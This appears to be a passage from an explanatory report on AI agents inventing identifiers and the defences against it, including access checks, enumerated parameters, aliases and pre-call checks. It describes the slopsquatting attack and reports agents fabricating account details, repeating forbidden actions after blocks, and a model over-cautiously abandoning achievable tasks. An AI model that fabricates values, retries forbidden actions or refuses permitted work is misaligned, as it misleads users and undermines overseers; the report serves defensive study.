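Guessed numbers sometimes match real records, and whether this exposes anyone's data depends on how the system checks access. A shop's support agent often connects to the database through a single account that can read every order. Suppose the agent makes up order number 3107654 while talking to Ms Ortiz, and that number belongs to Mr Lind's order. The database returns his order, perhaps with his address, because the account is allowed to read it. An agent with permission to make changes could also cancel the order.

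A check on each record prevents this. The program that runs the query adds a second condition:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_id = 3107654 AND customer_id = 20417;
```

The program takes 20417 from Ms Ortiz's login and doesn't let the model choose it. Mr Lind's order, 3107654, belongs to a different account, so the query returns nothing. The agent may then wrongly conclude that the order doesn't exist, but it can't reveal what the order contains.

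Security specialists call the lack of such a check broken object-level authorization. It is an old weakness of web services, and attackers exploit it by trying one record number after another. An agent's guess has the same effect without hostile intent. An attacker could also type numbers into the chat and have the agent look them up.

### Invented package names

Anyone can claim an unused identifier in an open registry, whereas an outsider normally can't choose a shop's order numbers. Programmers get much of their code from two such registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A single command downloads and installs whatever package has the given name.

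In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker asks models many programming questions, collects the names of nonexistent packages from their answers, then registers one of those names and uploads malicious code under it. A developer who later asks a similar question may receive the same name and install the package. The attacker needs no privileged access to the model, the developer's computer or the registry.

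Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of their package references, and open models invented 21.7%. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In November he checked the package names against the live registries. He counted a name as invented if no package had it when the model wrote it.

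| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by one measure and the lowest by the other, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Newer models have since replaced all five, and the five answered without searching the registries, so the figures don't measure how often a coding agent that can search them would invent a name.

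Churilov's first versions gave higher rates, from 4.6% to 6.1% of mentions. The largest correction concerned packages that have one name in the registry and another in code. The models had written correct code, but the original check counted the name used in code as an invented package. Outdated package lists caused more false alarms.

The models often invented the same package names, including 104 that all five produced. An attacker who registers one of these 104 could reach users of several companies' models. Just over half of them differ from an existing package's name by a single character. Outsiders can't register four of them, which are in a part of npm reserved for one organisation.

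Within about six months, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%). One of the packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to keep attackers from taking the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries deleted it.

Churilov's list of names that all five models invented was public by mistake from April 30 to November 7, which allowed a test of whether publicity attracts attackers. Only one of the 104 published names was registered in that time, about the same rate as among the unpublished names. But the groups were too small for the study to reliably detect anything less than a rise from 1% to about 10%.

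A package name that fails an existence check one day may pass the next if someone registers it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own computer, using 300 prompts that included deliberate bait. Half of the names it classed as hallucinated already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. For these names, a successful lookup shows only that someone has uploaded a package, which may be unrelated to the one the developer needs.

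## Which measures prevent invented identifiers, and what do they cost?

The most reliable measures remove the need for the model to write identifiers. A tool can accept only values from a fixed list, or a search program can find matching records for the model to choose from, though the model can still choose the wrong one. Checking calls before they run stops some of these mistakes, but it also blocks some correct calls, and the agent doesn't always find another way to finish the task. In one test, a design that used a language model to check each action used at least twice as many tokens and hardly changed the share of tasks completed.

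### Enumerated parameters

In the manufacturing experiment, enumerated parameters cut the share of calls with an invented identifier from 43% to zero. If the yield tool accepts only the station codes S1 to S6, a query for "Bonding-Station" can't run.

The list works only if software enforces it, because a model can make calls that don't match a tool's definition. Programmer Simon Willison's blog describes Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 making malformed calls to one editing tool, which older Claude models did not do. One suggested reason is that Anthropic trained the newer models on its own editing tools, which made them worse at using other people's.

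Software can enforce a list of allowed values by blocking every token that would lead to a value outside it, or by checking the finished call and refusing it if the value isn't listed, as the Siemens platform in Chethan's experiment did. The choice matters when no listed value fits, such as when a user asks about the painting station and the factory has none. With blocked tokens, the model has to write one of the six codes, and the agent reports figures from a real but wrong station. With a check on the finished call, the model can write "Painting" and receive an error. Adding "none of these" to the list helps under either method, provided the model uses it.

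#### How a stale list rejected valid codes

The list also has to match the database. A mismatch occurred during the development of Chethan's system, even though the simulator and the tools read their codes from the same configuration file, which according to the paper makes a mismatch impossible. After a switch from the aircraft-parts plant, which had 24 failure codes, to the medicine plant, which had 27, the software kept using a stored copy of the old tool definition and rejected three valid codes. Chethan fixed the fault by making the software discard the stored copy whenever it loads a different plant.

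The paper doesn't explain why only three codes were affected. The two plants' failure types, such as bond-line voids and tablet hardness, seem to have little in common, so the old list should have blocked most of the 27. An outdated list can also accept a retired code that no longer matches any rows.

#### Limits of a list

A call can combine valid values in an invalid way. Anthropic points out on its engineering blog that tool definitions can't express which combinations of parameters make sense. In Chethan's factories, each failure code belongs to one station, so a query for bonding voids at the riveting station would pass the checks against both lists and find nothing.

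All 72 calls with enumerated parameters returned correct results, but this is weak evidence about how often models choose the wrong value in general. Five of the six sites had only six stations, and the questions named the station clearly. A model choosing among hundreds of similar supplier codes would have more chances to pick the wrong one.

Long lists are also impractical. OpenAI allows at most 1,000 enumerated values in a definition, according to the developer Nikhil Verma in *LLMs as Unreliable Narrators*, while the online shop has 4 million orders. Even a short list takes work to maintain. Each of Chethan's configuration files took four to eight hours of programming and one to three days of research into the industry, although the files also define products, shifts and much else.

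### Searching first, then choosing

For large databases, a developer can add a resolver, a tool that turns a name or description into a few candidate records. The model then picks a candidate instead of recalling an identifier. A resolver almost eliminated invented SNOMED CT codes in the test by Born and colleagues. The only two came from Claude Opus 4.6, for "leptomeningeal enhancement" (a finding on brain scans), and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for "foot drop". Restricting the parameter to an enumerated list of the five candidates would have blocked both.

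A resolver can't help if its results omit the right record, which may explain why the models in that study also found fewer of the correct codes with retrieval. If the search lists the right record with probability *r* and the model then picks it with probability *s*, the agent finds it with probability *r* × *s*, or about 93% when *r* is 95% and *s* is 98%. A longer list of candidates raises *r* but may lower *s*, because it gives the model more records that resemble the right one.

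In the 5% of cases where the right record is missing from the candidates, a format that requires a choice always produces a wrong identifier. The agent needs a way to reject all the candidates and search again, and enough detail to tell them apart, such as a date and a postcode for each of several customers called Ortiz. These details and the extra search take time and tokens, and may expose personal data to an agent that needs only one of the records.

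### Short aliases for long identifiers

After a search, the model still has to copy an identifier into its next call. A UUID has 36 characters, and one wrong character makes it useless. Verma's solution is to give the model a short alias instead:

1. A search returns a record whose identifier is f69ad989-020e-49c0-b4bb-c779ac356557.
2. The program assigns it the alias ITEM-1 and stores the pair. The next record becomes ITEM-2.
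3. The program replaces each identifier with its alias before the result reaches the model. If a record turns up again later, it keeps its alias.
4. The model writes ITEM-1 in its next call, and the program looks up the stored UUID and runs the query with it.
5. If the model writes an alias that the program never assigned, the lookup fails and the program can return an error.

Verma says this greatly reduces invented identifiers but gives no measurements. *Using Plain Integers in MCP Tool Parameters Cuts Agent Errors* (Bhayani, 2026) recommends plain integers over UUIDs for the same reason, also without figures.

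The closest measurements come from *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), which tested how accurately leading models copy strings of 128 to 4,095 letters, made up only of *a* and *b*. Every model became less accurate as the strings grew longer, and accuracy was especially poor when a string repeated similar passages. This supports shorter identifiers in principle, but even the shortest strings were more than three times as long as a UUID. The result also doesn't show how many errors an alias would prevent in a database query.

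Aliases also make some errors harder to detect. A miscopied UUID matches nothing, but if the model writes ITEM-2 instead of ITEM-12, the lookup succeeds and returns a different item. Sequential aliases have an occupancy close to 100%, like the help desk's ticket numbers. Random three-letter aliases avoid most of this problem because there are 17,576 possible combinations. If 12 are in use, a random guess has less than a 0.1% chance of matching one.

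The program also has to handle failures carefully. Verma's example code for decoding a list of results logs an unknown alias and drops the item, so the user could receive a shorter list without any warning. His example for enumerated titles has a similar fault, because it labels the second of two items called "Jacket" as "Jacket (2)", then looks for that label among the original titles and can't find it.

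### Passing references to stored rows

An alias stands for one identifier, but a reference can stand for a whole table. A program keeps the table in memory while the model decides what to do with it. The flight-search agent that Hoang studied works this way, and it was correct roughly twice as often as the version in which the model retyped the records.

Keeping the rows out of the model's text also saved time and money. An average turn took 4.9 seconds instead of 31.7, and a correct answer cost about 1.2 cents at every table size. When the model re-typed the rows, a correct answer cost $2.53 for tables of more than 100 rows, though this is a rough estimate because the model got only one answer right at that size. Re-typing with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, cost about twelve times as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash with stored rows and was still less accurate.

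The stored-row version still got 26 turns wrong. In 22 of them, the model chose the wrong filter settings, so the user saw real flights that didn't match the request. A reference can't prevent this, because the model still selects the rows.

References can also cause new mistakes if the agent has several copies of the data. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that ran a simulator and then reported a result. When the software saved the simulator's report to a file instead of placing it in the model's input, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points. One reason was that the agent stopped reading the report and answered from a file it had created, which gave the same result with more digits. To address this, the researchers told the agent which file to trust. A shop's agent could similarly rely on its own notes about an order instead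 of the stored record.

### Checks before a call runs

The format, existence, match and provenance checks can run before a call takes effect. If one fails, the program can block the call and return the reason so that the model can try again.

*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents E-Ledger, a harness (the software around a model that manages its tools and memory) for office workflows that includes such a step. When the "ID Validation Feedback" field in its prompts contains a message, the model must revise its response using only confirmed identifiers from its input. E-Ledger also keeps a running record of identifiers and other facts from earlier tool results, so the model can look them up.

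Gao and colleagues didn't measure the effect of the validation field separately, but they removed the running record from a version of the system that used the model GLM-5.3-Flash. The share of tasks completed without breaking a rule fell from 75% to 65%, a difference of only two of the 20 test tasks.

#### Read-only checks written in code

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured how blocking an agent's calls affects task success on the airline tasks of τ²-Bench. The tools in these tasks check that a reservation exists but often don't enforce the airline's rules, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking without receiving an error.

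The researchers wrote four small programs that inspect each proposed change and the current database before the change runs. Three enforce rules on cancellations, baggage and passenger numbers. The fourth blocks changes to any record that the agent hasn't read in the current session, which makes it similar to a provenance check. When a program blocks a change, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

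With GPT-4o-mini, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat test with 750 runs of each version gave nearly the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test, and the gain is only slightly larger than its margin of error. The checks need no calls to a language model, so they cost little to run.

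Most of the gain came from tasks where a check blocked something. With GPT-4o-mini, this happened in 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose by 19.2 percentage points. They therefore contributed about 10 points of the 12.4-point overall gain (26/50 × 19.2).

Reddy and colleagues then compared the blocked calls with the correct solutions. They also removed one check at a time from a set of five, which included an extra rule on cheap fares.

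| Check | Calls blocked | Blocked correctly | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | −2 |
| Record read before a change | 90 | 70 | +3 |
| Baggage rules | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 15 | +6 |
| Passenger numbers | 9 | 9 | +4 |

The baggage check was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. The read-before-change check was usually right, but removing it slightly improved success. Agents sometimes failed to recover even from a correct block. In all five attempts at one task, the agent repeated the forbidden action until the run failed. The paper credits nearly the whole gain to the cancellation check, but removing that check from the set lowered success by only two points, so its contribution is less certain than that suggests.

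The checks did not help where the tools already enforced the rules. On eight retail tasks, the success rate was 62.5% without the checks and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a programming error that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted. Reddy and colleagues tested the airline checks on the same tasks they had used to write them, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

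#### Checks by a language model

Some systems check each action with a language model instead of a program. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the older τ-bench airline and retail tasks, comparing three versions of an agent. In the basic version, the agent acted directly. In the other two, the same model planned, proposed and then checked each action. One verifier applied general criteria, and the other also had the company's rules. After three rejections in a row, the software carried out the last proposal anyway.

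| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with rules | Tokens with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 25.3% | 23.3% | 2.7–2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 20.0% | 21.5% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 26.0% | 25.3% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 2.0–2.2 times |

The percentages are the share of tasks completed, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Some of the extra tokens come from planning rather than verification. Both models are small, and stronger ones may make better use of a rejection.

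Agents rarely succeeded even without a rejection, though Sah and colleagues emphasise how rarely they succeeded after one. Across the two versions with a verifier, agents completed 21.3% of runs that had no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% of runs that had only rejections, and 7.7% of runs that had both rejections and tool errors. More retries would probably not have helped. In 28 runs, the verifier rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, and only one of those runs succeeded.

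The verifiers also failed to stop many invented values. In one retail conversation with the basic version, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent searched for an account under the name John Doe and the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted them. An audit program flagged a "data integrity" violation in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, meaning the agent had made up a value or used an identifier that no tool had returned.

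That figure probably overstates how often the model invented identifiers. The paper's definition requires an identifier to come from the database, so the audit may also have flagged numbers the customer had typed. In the paper's table, 93.7% is a share of all runs, but in its text, it is a share of violations. Sah and colleagues propose, but didn't test, a program that would reject any identifier missing from the session's earlier results. That program would have stopped the search for John Doe. Reddy and colleagues' read-before-change check is the closest tested equivalent, and 20 of its 90 blocks were wrong.

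#### Retrying after a partial failure

Returning an error so that the agent can try again is risky if part of the action has already taken effect. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined agents that write a block of code containing several changes. If the block fails halfway, the agent rewrites it and continues, and may repeat changes that had already succeeded. In records from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, 30 of 143 partial failures with a clear outcome led to harm that remained at the end of the run. Adjusting for how the sample was drawn gives an estimated rate of 24.6%.

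Many services prevent duplicates by accepting an identifier for each operation and ignoring a second request with the same one. In a pilot with 17 cases, letting the model write this identifier made no detectable difference, because the model wrote a new one when it repeated the operation. The surrounding program should therefore generate the identifier and reuse it for every retry.

### Replies that separate a missing record from an empty result

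A tool can help an agent recover by distinguishing an unknown identifier from a valid search with no results. For the factory's yield tool, the two replies could look like this:

```
{"status": "unknown_station", "given": "Bonding-Station",
 "valid": ["S1", "S2", "S3", "S4", "S5", "S6"]}

{"status": "no_rows", "station": "S4", "period": "last week"}
```

After the first reply, the agent can choose S4 and try again. After the second, it can report that the bonding station has no data for that week. The software that runs Chethan's tools returns the valid codes in this way instead of an empty result, but the experiment didn't measure how well a model recovers when it receives them.

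Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, tested the wording of search-tool replies in a research system at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The tools worked correctly, but their replies left out important details, such as a limit on the number of results or which database an identifier belonged to. When agents received the same results with these details added, they made substantially fewer unsupported claims for three of the four types of failure. In one test, language models acting as verifiers accepted a wrong answer all 90 times with the original wording and rejected it all 90 times with the complete wording. Verifiers may therefore need more complete tool replies to find an agent's mistakes.

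Detailed replies take more tokens and can reveal private information. A shop shouldn't tell a customer that an order number exists but belongs to someone else. For customer records, it is safer to reply "no such order in this account" both when the order doesn't exist and when it belongs to another customer. A search that fails to complete still needs its own status.

### Permission to abstain or ask

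If no record fits, the agent needs a permitted way to report that or ask a question. This takes no effort to add, but some models then stop working on tasks they could complete. Training can have a similar drawback. After training, the Minitron model made fewer unjustified tool calls but also fewer justified ones.

Gao and colleagues' results show why the completion rate alone is a poor measure of this drawback. Without E-Ledger, GPT-5.6-Terra completed 11 of 20 tasks (55%) but broke a rule in four of them. With E-Ledger, it completed seven (35%) and broke no rules. The number of tasks completed safely was therefore seven in both cases. The average cost per task rose from $1.36 to $2.78 with E-Ledger.

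GPT-5.6-Terra still showed signs of excess caution. After the researchers improved the harness using practice tasks, it completed 13 tasks, all safely, so it had previously left at least six achievable tasks unfinished. Even with the improved harness, it often stopped when an action raised a concern instead of looking for a permitted alternative. The effect depended on the model. With the original harness, safe completions rose from five to ten for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but fell from seven to six for GLM-5.3-Flash. A developer can detect excess caution only by including tasks where the record exists and counting how often the agent fails to return it.

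### A design for an order-lookup agent

The online shop could combine several of these measures. Suppose Ms Ortiz logs in and asks whether her jacket has shipped. The design works as follows:

1. The program restricts every query to the account in her login.
2. The model calls a search tool with the word "jacket". The tool searches only her orders and returns up to ten, with the item and date of each.
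3. The program replaces the order numbers with random three-letter aliases, which are valid only in this conversation.
4. To open an order, the model writes one of these aliases. The program checks the finished call and returns an error if it never issued the alias. After two such errors, it transfers the conversation to an employee.
5. The program displays the order number, item and delivery status directly from the database. The model writes only the accompanying text, and the program blocks any order number in it.

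Ms Ortiz has bought two jackets, so the search returns this:

```
{"status": "found", "shown": 2, "total": 2, "orders": [
  {"ref": "RKD", "item": "rain jacket",  "date": "2026-11-02"},
  {"ref": "TMB", "item": "denim jacket", "date": "2026-11-20"}]}
```

The agent should ask which jacket she means. If she answers "the denim one", the agent opens TMB, and the program displays order 4829173 with its delivery status without the model ever reading or writing the order number.

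If Ms Ortiz types an order number herself, the program reads it from her message and looks it up in her account. If it finds the order, it gives the model an alias for it. Otherwise it returns "no such order in this account". Before cancelling an order, the program shows her the item and date and waits for her to confirm. It also generates the identifier for the cancellation, so a retry can't carry it out twice.

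| Possible failure | What stops it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes up an order number | The tool accepts only issued aliases | A random three-letter guess matches one of the two aliases about once in 8,800 tries |
| The model opens a stranger's order | Every query includes the account from the login | Someone else may be using Ms Ortiz's login |
| The model miscopies an order number | The program displays the number itself | The model may confuse RKD with TMB |
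| Ms Ortiz mistypes an order number | The lookup covers only her account | The mistyped number may match another of her orders |
| The model chooses the wrong jacket | The display shows the item and date, and she must confirm any change | She may not notice the mistake |
| The search misses the order | The model can search again or ask for more details | The agent may wrongly tell her that the order doesn't exist |
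| The search system is down | The tool reports a failure, not an empty list | The agent may still describe the failure incorrectly |
| The model makes up a delivery date | The program displays the real status | The accompanying text may contradict it |

The design adds a search to every request and requires the shop to store aliases for each conversation. Employees also have to handle the conversations that the agent can't finish. Before using the design, the shop could run test requests and count how often the agent fails to find the order when only one matches, chooses an order without asking when several match, and describes an order that doesn't exist when none match.
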